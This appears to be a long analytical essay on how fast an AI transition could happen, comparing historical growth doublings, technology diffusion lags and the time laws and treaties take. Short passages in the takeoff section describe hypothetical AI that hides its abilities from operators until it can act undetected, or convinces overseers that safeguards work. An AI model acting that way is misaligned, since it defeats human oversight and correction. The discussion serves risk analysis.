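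A likely cause of the slowdown is that people in rich countries have fewer children, so more wealth no longer brings more workers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population could not double in much less than ten or twenty years without radical changes in fertility, but that this might not limit growth if machines can replace human labour. The post leaves open whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown is the better guide. History alone probably can't settle the question, because the answer depends on whether AI can replace human workers, and the growth models differ on that point.

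### Past jumps in output

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same four-to-one ratio to past growth. For each date in a world output series, mostly De Long's, AI Impacts calculated how long output took to double and checked whether it had already doubled in at most four times as long. If it hadn't, the economy had accelerated more sharply than Christiano's test allows.

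The search found two apparent cases:

- World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
- It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Records from before then are sparse, but at the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

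The doubling of output in the 300 years after 1300 was a near miss. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. AI Impacts treats this as a different kind of event because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and some of the later growth was recovery.

The first of the two cases is sensitive to small errors. If output in 4000 BC was just 12% higher than De Long's estimate, it had already doubled in the previous 4,000 years and the case no longer counts. De Long mentions one researcher whose population estimate for around 5000 BC is eight times everyone else's. The second case, from the beginning of farming, is less sensitive to small errors but rests on even less data.

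On De Long's figures, world output doubled about seventeen times between 10,000 BC and 2000, and none of the roughly fifteen doublings since 3000 BC failed Christiano's test. The Industrial Revolution didn't come close to failing it. Output doubled over about 130 years before it doubled over fifty to eighty, so by his standard it was a slow takeoff. A takeoff that failed the test would be very unusual, though it may have a precedent.

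A takeoff that fit the historical pattern could still be unusual. The fastest doubling of world output so far took thirteen to fifteen years, and a quarter of that is between three and four years, so a four-year doubling that followed directly from present growth would only just fit. It would be a sharper acceleration, relative to everything before it, than any since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution. An eight-year doubling in between would make the change more gradual, but even that would be far faster than any doubling so far.

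The two ancient exceptions are no guide to coping with such a change, because each doubling took at least a thousand years and nobody alive at the time would have noticed anything sudden.

### Danger before growth

All these comparisons measure the pace of takeoff by economic output. Kokotajlo, who led the search for precedents, has since argued that output is the wrong measure. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but the two may follow from different advances and after different delays.

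Suppose AI that could greatly speed up the economy arrives in 2031, but companies need four years to build the factories and robots to use it. AI that could help a small group seize power arrives in 2032, and the group needs one year to use it. The point of no return then comes in 2033, two years before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo says that different delays could reverse the order, but he sees no strong reason for the two dates to coincide.

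He gives several ways control could be lost first. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret and off the market. Persuasion tools might damage public debate until people could no longer agree on how to deal with AI. An AI with harmful goals might not need to defeat anyone if it could convince those in charge that the safeguards were working.

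Kokotajlo also cites the history of European expansion. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was growing by only about 0.4% a year. Peoples who waited for world output to jump before worrying about European power would have reacted far too late.

Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. On Maddison's figures, Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the earlier rate would have multiplied the world's population more than four-thousandfold if it had lasted from 5000 BC to 1000 AD. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. Disease was also responsible for much of the conquerors' success in the Americas, which further weakens the comparison with AI.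 But Christiano's objection applies only to growth in the leading countries, and the warning would still have come late in figures for world output.

Yudkowsky goes further and expects no economic warning at all. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he disagrees with Christiano about how quickly useful AI would reach the market. He thinks world output tends to return to its trend whatever people invent. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little. Similarly, an AI that learned to drive perfectly might still need official permission to use the road. He expects output to stay on trend until some system is capable enough to bypass people altogether.

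He adds that a weaker system might deliberately hide its abilities, and that a small increase in ability could then completely change its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, because it would expect them to catch it, but one that could hide all of them would act.

His argument works best for regulated goods and physical products. Companies can use AI to write software or answer customers without waiting years for a licence, and if that work became valuable enough, it would show up in economic output. He may still be right that some dangerous system appears first, but that depends on how early dangerous abilities come, and growth statistics contain almost no information about that.

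### How much warning output would give

Even if growth comes first, the warning may be short. Christiano sketched a simple case in which AI can replace people at any task, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose people produce 81 units every year, while AI starts at 1 unit and triples each year, to 3, 9, 27, 81 and then 243.

Total output goes from 82 units to 84, 90, 108, 162 and 324, growing by about 2% in the first year, then 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. In the four years before the final one, it almost doubles, from 82 to 162. If human output also grows by about half a percent a year, the doubling is complete and the takeoff counts as slow.

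Someone who watched only total output would have little time to react. The first year's 2% would be easy to miss, because if human output kept growing at its current 3%, total growth that year would be about 5.4%, less than the 6.5% the world recorded in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. The second year's growth would look strange, but sceptics could still call it a rebound or an error, and statisticians would publish the figure only after the year had ended. By then the one-year doubling would be two years from starting and three from finishing. If a government began drafting a law then and needed three years to put it into force, the law would take effect just after output had doubled in a single year.

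If AI output quadruples each year instead, the takeoff counts as fast, and total output grows by about 9%, 33% and 100% in the last three years. The "slow" takeoff here gives roughly one more year of warning.

Christiano thinks real growth would be more gradual than this, because people and AI would make each other more productive and some tasks would still need people. Even so, he has raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast.

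AI's own output would give an earlier signal. World output was about $180 trillion in 2025, in 2021 prices. On that scale, AI output in the example starts at about $2.2 trillion a year and would have been about $80 billion three years earlier. Someone who tracked the AI industry could see its output tripling annually seven years before it matched all human work. Hanson found a similar pattern in the past. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since around 1750, although world output at first took around a century to double.

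The earlier signal is less reliable. Hanson also points out that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits their growth. Most industries that triple for a few years never transform the world, so a government that acted on industry figures would sometimes act unnecessarily. If it waited until the trend appeared in world output, it would make fewer mistakes but have far less time to correct them.

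Ordinary growth is also weak evidence that AI is safe. Economists who expect weak links to hold back AI predict that output will stay near its trend, and Yudkowsky predicts the same until the day of the catastrophe he expects. Another ten years of 3% growth would therefore not count against his view. Fast growth is not necessarily harmful, and it greatly benefited South Koreans. But nobody has ever run courts, tax systems or arms agreements in a world economy that doubled in four years.

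Kokotajlo would rather track conditions more closely related to the danger, such as whether AI systems fail in small ways that people can learn from, how many projects are near the frontier, how much their systems differ, and how seriously people take the risk. These are harder to measure than output, but more directly relevant to whether people could still correct a mistake.

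## How long earlier technologies took to spread, and how AI compares

A new technology can't raise output until people use it, and in the past that has often taken decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case that AI will change the world slowly on this delay, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will transform the economy over decades, as earlier tools did. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

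Narayanan and Kapoor split the route from research to economic change into four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a single person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In his slide talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption.

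Suppose a method takes two years to invent, three to turn into a good product and fifteen to spread. If AI did the inventing instantly, the total would fall only from twenty years to eighteen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say their forecast would hold no matter how fast AI research went. The forecast would fail if AI also shortened the later stages, which they think unlikely.

They expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of the systems used simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in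 internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

Trial and error is also slower when errors are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but safety limited how far they could expand each round of driving, so the process took more than two decades. Less dangerous work is often slow to learn because employees never write down much of what they know. An AI system then has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each company, and privacy rules can stop companies from pooling what their systems learn.

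The list of fifty systems is weaker evidence than the other examples. If complex models predict a person's future hardly any better than simple ones, public agencies may have had little reason to switch. A system that could do a week of a lawyer's work in an hour would give its buyer a much stronger reason to switch.

### How factories adopted electric power

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electric power was "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

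In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and the machines stood in a line along it. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory. To do so, they had to change their buildings, how they controlled production, and how they hired and trained workers. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to find it by experiment.

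A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the owner who only replaced the engine. Drafting a contract may take half as long, but the client still won't get it until Thursday if the partner who has to approve it is busy until then. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier technology had already made them efficient.

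AI may spread faster than electric motors did. Factory owners had to buy motors and often rebuild their factories, while a company can install software in an afternoon. A capable AI system might also help a company redesign its work, which a motor couldn't do. Some delay would remain, because the company would still have to run a new arrangement for a while to find out whether it works.

Electrification may not be the best precedent. The economist Paul Krugman accepts that it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. But he gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and to the boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early in the 2000s. A long wait followed by a large gain is therefore only one of the patterns AI could follow.

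### Measured adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured how long 15 technologies took to spread in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records of when a technology first came into use are patchy, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later use. In their model, a country gains a great deal from the first versions of a technology and less from each further one, so use grows steeply at first and then levels off. Telephones had probably arrived recently in a country where their use was still growing steeply, and earlier in one where it had levelled off.

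The average lag is a poor guide to any one technology, including AI, because lags differ so much from one technology to another. In Comin and Hobijn (2008), a draft of the same paper, the average lag is 47 years and the standard deviation is 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between countries for 18%.

Lags have also become much shorter. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years overall, but it fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. Some of that fall may only reflect how new the later technologies are, because one invented in 2005 can't yet have taken 30 years to arrive anywhere. But Comin and Hobijn had already found lags shortening throughout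 the two centuries they studied, starting long before digital technology.

Fifteen years is still a long time in a takeoff, enough for the whole run of doublings from eight years down to one.

An adoption lag can be longer or shorter than the time a technology takes to transform an economy. It includes the wait in poor countries far from where the technology began, so it can overstate the delay in the countries that use it first. It also ends when the technology arrives, and widespread use may come much later. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies, estimates separately how late each technology reached a country and how intensively people there used it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The gap in use has widened for older technologies, even though newer inventions reach poor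 countries sooner. Only the technologies from after 2000 show signs of the gap closing.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that, for a typical technology, the gap between countries' levels of use shrinks by about 4% a year. At that rate, the gap takes about seventeen years to halve. Gaps closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

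AI software reaches other countries almost immediately. Someone with an internet connection can often use a new chatbot on the day of its release, so the delay that Comin and Hobijn measured has become very short for the simplest uses of AI. Early access doesn't establish how intensively people will use AI, or how soon.

### Trying AI and reorganising work around it

In August 2024, a survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI only occasionally, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between about 0.1% and 0.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that comparing the number of users exaggerates AI's relative speed, because personal computers were expensive and chatbots can be free. Measured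 by hours of use, AI might have spread more slowly than the computer did.

They developed this point in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, under the motto "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it much or change how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A year later it apparently had only about 200 million, because the people who were curious enough to try it at once had already done so. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

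Surveys of particular professions can mislead in the same way. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but it counted software that types up dictated notes. About 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people feel that AI is spreading fast. In the 1990s, most people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and meanwhile they got some experience with it at work or at a friend's house. A new AI tool is available the day people hear of it, so they have to decide immediately whether to use it, usually while being told they will fall behind if they don't.

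Some barriers to using a technology can be removed quickly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, automatically chose when to think at length, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Few people had bothered to open the menu for selecting those models, and a single product update removed that obstacle. Other barriers can be removed only if many people agree. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from not modernising is obvious to everyone. A forecast of "decades" fits barriers of this kind much better than those a product update can remove.

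Low use in 2024 is also compatible with very different speeds. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, which the economist Zvi Griliches fitted in 1957 to farmers' adoption of hybrid corn. If everyone eventually adopts, the share of adopters at time t is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which half have adopted, and k sets the speed. At first the share grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, and it slows down as fewer people are left to adopt. Suppose the share of working hours that involve AI followed this curve, starting from the range of 0.5% to 3.5% in 2024. If it began by doubling every year, it would reach half of all hours in five to eight years. If it began by doubling every four years, that would take about nineteen to thirty-one. A single survey can't distinguish between these paths, and Comin and colleagues found that the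 S-curve stops fitting once researchers measure how intensively people use a technology.

The 2024 survey also came before most of the relevant progress. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 is probably an overestimate, and software engineers at an AI company are close to the most favourable case. But figures from 2024 don't show how intensively people use the systems of late 2026.

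Counting users can miss large changes in how people work. In one company, all hundred employees might ask a chatbot a question each week. In another, five people might supervise AI agents that handle every invoice, while the other ninety-five never use AI. A survey would find 100% adoption in the first company and 5% in the second, though only the second has reorganised its work. Hours worked, headcount and the time from an invoice's arrival to its payment would be better measures of that change.

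The wider economy showed little sign of upheaval in the spring of 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs. American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that looked vulnerable. These conditions fit a slow transition at this stage, but they also roughly fit the start of a short takeoff, as in Christiano's example.

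### From the steam engine to a child's education

The writer Jason Crawford also expects the transition to take decades, as he argues in *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Someone who saw it might have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

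After Newcomen built his engine, steam power took more than fifty years to spread widely in factories and about a hundred in ships and locomotives. The engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not mills, so at first the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water uphill and let it flow over a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it paid only where coal was cheap, and it was far too heavy to put on wheels. Steam engines never became light enough for farms, where tractors caught on only with the internal combustion engine. In the meantime, railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between stations and farms.

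Most of these delays came from developing the engine itself. In 1750, for example, nobody could build a steam locomotive. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, Crawford's best example, steam, is mostly about slow invention and innovation, while factory electrification is about slow diffusion. This matters for AI because AI research could speed up invention in particular. In October 2024, Crawford listed things AI still lacked, including memory and the ability to plan or check facts, and expected them to come with time. If developers supply them in a few years, the comparison with steam weakens considerably, but the comparison with electric motors still holds.

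Crawford thinks an "intelligence age" could follow the agricultural and industrial ages, and that sustained growth of 10% a year or more is "not-crazy". He also notes that each great transition has been faster than the last, since agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. If agriculture took four thousand years and industry two hundred, industry spread twenty times faster, and the same speed-up again would mean the next transition takes ten years. Two cases are far too few for a forecast, but they give no clear reason to expect several decades rather than one.

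Even "decades" may be less reassuring than it sounds. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will finish university in about 2043. If the transition takes twenty years and ends with machines doing most paid work, it will be nearly over before that child looks for a first job. Parents and schools would have to prepare children for an economy that nobody can yet describe. This reply to Crawford assumes that "decades" means only two and that AI eventually takes over most paid work. Crawford doesn't predict the end of paid work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new tasks, many of which involve supervising AI.

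The length of a career is a useful yardstick for judging the speed of a transition, even if most paid work survives. Suppose a career lasts forty years and the workers in an occupation are spread evenly over all ages. If the occupation disappears steadily over forty years, nobody has to lose a job, because employers can stop hiring as people retire. If it disappears over twenty, half the workers have to leave before retirement. Engines replaced horses slowly enough for several generations to choose other work, but a twenty-year transition would happen in the middle of people's careers.

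Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, remarks that before ChatGPT, most people would have thought it quite fast for AI to emerge over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that slow change can still be disruptive, pointing out that the Industrial Revolution brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and, in response, socialism. A technology that spreads slowly can still have extraordinary effects eventually. Farming took thousands of years to spread and changed almost everything about how people lived.

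### What can happen before AI spreads

Some of AI's effects can occur before the rest of the economy adopts it. When an AI company uses its own model for research, it skips most of the later stages. It doesn't have to find a customer, negotiate a contract or persuade a cautious manager. Its staff are also among the most experienced users in the world. This helps explain the hundredfold growth over six months that OpenAI reported in its internal coding by AI.

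In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander treats self-improving AI as central to their disagreement. They hardly discussed it in their original essay, and explained why in September 2025. They think the field is nowhere near self-improvement, and they don't think achieving it would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie mostly outside the systems and a better design can't remove them. For example, a hospital would still have to test even an excellent diagnostic system on patients.

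Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and still underestimate what happens inside AI companies. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, which allows for AI research to accelerate for several years while most firms carry on much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it.

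The combination would be fairly harmless if AI could affect the world only through ordinary commercial use, but a criminal can use AI to break into a bank that hasn't adopted it. Thompson accepts the slow forecast for jobs but still thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because AI can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor stood by their forecast for the labour market but agreed that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

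Their optimism about attacks rests instead on defenders being able to use AI too. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years. Although anyone could download them, they became standard tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones.

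The argument that AI will spread slowly is less reassuring when it applies to defences. Attackers can start using a new model straight away, but a hospital has to buy defensive tools, train its staff and fit the tools into systems that it can't easily switch off. If a dangerous ability becomes freely available after six months and a hospital needs three years to adopt the defence, the hospital is exposed for two and a half years. A software company can sometimes protect all its customers at once with a single update. The risk is greatest for old equipment that nobody updates any more and for small institutions that have no one to install the update.

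## How long laws, rules and treaties usually take

A hospital can buy a defence against AI-assisted attacks as soon as it has the money. Governments often have to agree on a new rule before they can act, and noticing the problem, deciding on a response and putting it into effect can each take years. The last stage may mean waiting for countries to ratify a treaty or for companies to redesign their products.

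Most systematic counts cover only the deciding stage, from when an agency announces that it is working on a rule, or a legislature receives a proposal, until the final text appears.

### American regulations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace-safety standards, has one of the slowest rulemaking records. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. These standards took an average of seven years and nine months to go from the first public announcement to the final rule. The median was about the same, and the range was 15 months to 19 years. Thirteen standards took less than four years.

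On average, OSHA took about four and a half of those years to publish a draft. Courts require the agency to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. Staff collect much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, usually only with the employer's permission. Designing a survey of an industry and getting it approved takes at least a year. Work on one standard can also stop when priorities shift and staff concentrate on another.

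These figures leave out standards that OSHA had started but not finished. In 1997 it began work on a standard for silica dust, which scars the lungs, and it issued the final rule in 2016.

Broader counts give much shorter times. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee studied 14,495 federal rules that agencies began between 1988 and 2006. In a review of their work on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Cary Coglianese reports that agencies finished most of the rules well within two years. According to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency*, the Yackees found that the median time from draft to final rule was twelve months.

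*What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, covers 361 rules, all with large economic effects, that agencies issued between 2005 and 2014. Agencies took a median of 401 days to finish a rule, counting from its first notice in the government's published list of planned rules. They finished 46% within a year, but 11% took more than five years, and six rules took more than ten.

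The counts differ partly because they cover different kinds of rules. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, typically finished a major rule in just over a year, but many of its rules are annual updates to payment rates. The office that regulates air pollution typically took two and a half years. OSHA issued only four rules in the Cato sample, and they took an average of a decade. A rule on a new and disputed hazard, opposed by the companies it covers, probably resembles OSHA's rules more than a Medicare payment update. But OSHA must meet an unusually demanding standard in court, so its record is close to a worst case.

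White House review gets some of the blame for delays. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts the typical review at about two and a half months, a small part of the total. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that this figure excludes the time agencies spend preparing for review. The Yackees found that rules subject to review generally finished sooner than others, perhaps because agencies gave them more attention. Review added to the delay only in the minority of cases that had already stalled for other reasons.

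Agencies often miss the deadlines that Congress sets. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites a finding that the Environmental Protection Agency was late with 256 of the 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required by a set date. In a study of many agencies, rules with deadlines came out more than a year late on average. The Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required more than 400 rules within one year. By May 2023, agencies had written 224 of them, some of which were not yet final.

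Deadlines still seem to help. Congress or a court set timetables for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took an average of four years and seven months. For at least three of them, Congress had also let OSHA skip some of the usual steps.

### European laws

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, usually pass EU laws together. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* counts 415 laws that they adopted this way between July 2019 and July 2024. They adopted 86% at first reading, an average of 17 months after the European Commission proposed them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The rest went to what the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) calls an early second reading, and took an average of 39 months. The average for all 415 is therefore about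 20 months.

These are averages rather than medians, and individual laws vary widely. The Council blocked a directive on the number of women on company boards for ten years. But about ninety of the laws dealt with Brexit, the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, and Parliament used fast-track procedures for many of them. A law that doesn't respond to a crisis probably takes longer than the average.

EU laws also start to apply well after they are adopted. A directive usually gives member countries about two years to write national laws, so the typical time from proposal to application is closer to three years and eight months. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took longer. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018. The directive on company boards, which the Commission also proposed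 in 2012, gave companies until June 2026 to meet its targets.

### Treaties

A treaty usually takes effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it, so the wait after signing can be longer than the negotiations. The table lists eleven well-known treaties on weapons, the environment and the sea. They are not a random sample, and the table leaves out negotiations that never produced a treaty.

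| Treaty | Talks opened | Text adopted or signed | In force | Years from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 2.1 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | 2.4 |
| UN climate convention | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 3.1 |
| Paris Agreement | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 4.6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 4.9 |
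| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 5.7 |
| High Seas Treaty | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 | 7.4 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1995 | 1997 | 2005 | 9.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 17 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1973 | 1982 | 1994 | 21 |

The median for the eleven treaties is just under five years, of which the talks typically took about three. Three of the treaties took less than four years in all. The conditions for entry into force can matter as much as the negotiations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named countries. Several still refuse, so the treaty is not in force thirty years later.

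### Three cases from first warning to binding rule

These counts leave out the time it takes to notice a problem, which individual histories can include if they start from a dated warning. In the table below, noticing ends when a public body first accepts that there is a problem of national or international importance, and deciding ends when governments or regulators agree on a binding rule.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Putting into effect | Total |
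|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945–1970 | 5 months | 22.6 years | 1.7 years | 24.7 years |
| Ozone layer, 1974–1989 | 2.2 years | 11 years | 1.3 years | 14.5 years |
| American car safety, 1899–1968 | 25 years | 42 years | 11 months | 68 years |

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for a dangerous technology that gives countries military power. In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a group of scientists led by James Franck warned the American government that an arms race would follow unless countries agreed on international control. By November, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had publicly called for such control. An American plan for an international authority failed in the following years. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty came into force in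 March 1970, almost 25 years after the scientists' warning.

The long delay is weak evidence of how fast diplomats can work, because for most of those years the great powers wanted more nuclear weapons and had no interest in a treaty that might limit them. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, they agreed on a text in about three years. Governments also took smaller steps in the meantime, such as founding the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

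The ozone treaty is a good second case because many people regard it as the most successful environmental agreement ever made. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US National Academy of Sciences largely supported their argument in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. International talks moved slowly until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. The protocol came into force in January 1989.

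The problem was easier than most because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. The pace also varied widely over the 14 years. There was more progress in the two years after a visible and alarming sign of harm appeared than in the previous eleven, when the case for action rested on a sound theory.

Cars contrast with both because they were an ordinary commercial product that people liked, and no foreign rival stood in the way of regulation. In September 1899, a taxi in New York killed a pedestrian, Henry Bliss, the first recorded death of its kind in the United States. In 1924, with around 20,000 people dying on the roads each year, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover held a national conference on traffic safety. Congress did not pass a national vehicle-safety law until 1966, a year after Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in his book *Unsafe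 at Any Speed*. Regulators issued the first standards in January 1967 for cars built from January 1968.

The 68-year total depends heavily on where the count starts. The first standards took effect only a little over two years after Nader's book. Before then, states already licensed drivers and set speed limits, and deaths per mile driven fell by about three-quarters between the early 1920s and 1966. Officials had mostly blamed accidents on drivers, and it took them decades to accept that a better-designed car could save lives in a crash.

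Hindsight affects all three cases. People have warned about many technologies, and it is easier to identify the first important warning once we know the outcome. All three cases also ended in a rule, so we can't use them to learn about warnings that governments never acted on, or false alarms that they were right to ignore.

Deciding took by far the longest in each case. The last stage looks short partly because the table stops when a rule becomes legally binding. Cars built before 1968 stayed on the road for years afterwards, and the CFCs already in the atmosphere will last for decades.

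### Why waiting makes control harder

In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues published a book on what they called the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. The gap depends on how fast each changes. An average OSHA standard takes seven years and nine months. After that time, world output would be 1.3 times as large if it kept growing at about 3.4% a year, nearly four times as large if it doubled every four years, and more than 200 times as large if it doubled every year.

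But a law doesn't have to change every time technology does. A ban on fraud applies whether the swindler uses a telegraph, a telephone or an AI system. Slow lawmaking matters most when a rule describes particular machines or methods, or when a technology creates a danger that no existing law covers.

Faster lawmaking wouldn't solve a second problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, an American city could have kept cars off most of its streets with little disruption, but few people had reason to want that. By 1966, millions of Americans lived in suburbs that they could hardly leave without a car.

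A government can act most easily after a technology's harm becomes clear and before the technology is too entrenched to change. Suppose the harm becomes clear after two years and the technology is entrenched after eight. That leaves six years, enough for a law that takes four. If both happen twice as fast, the harm is clear after one year and the technology is entrenched after four, so a law that still takes four years arrives a year too late.

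A short takeoff may not shrink both periods equally. Some harms, like cancers caused by asbestos, take years to appear however fast the technology spreads, so the time left to act could shrink much more. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms will be slow to reorganise around AI, most of the economy will take a long time to depend on it. Governments would then have longer to act, at least against harms from ordinary commercial use.

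Collingridge thought people should prefer technologies that are easy to correct, and keep their options open while they learn, rather than have governments try to predict everything. For example, a power company might keep the staff and equipment to run its grid without AI for a few years after installing it. Such precautions can begin before anyone knows exactly what will go wrong.

### When delay is useful

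A slow response can also prevent mistakes. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited these vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the rules with heavy steam engines in mind, but they still applied when the first petrol cars arrived, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896.

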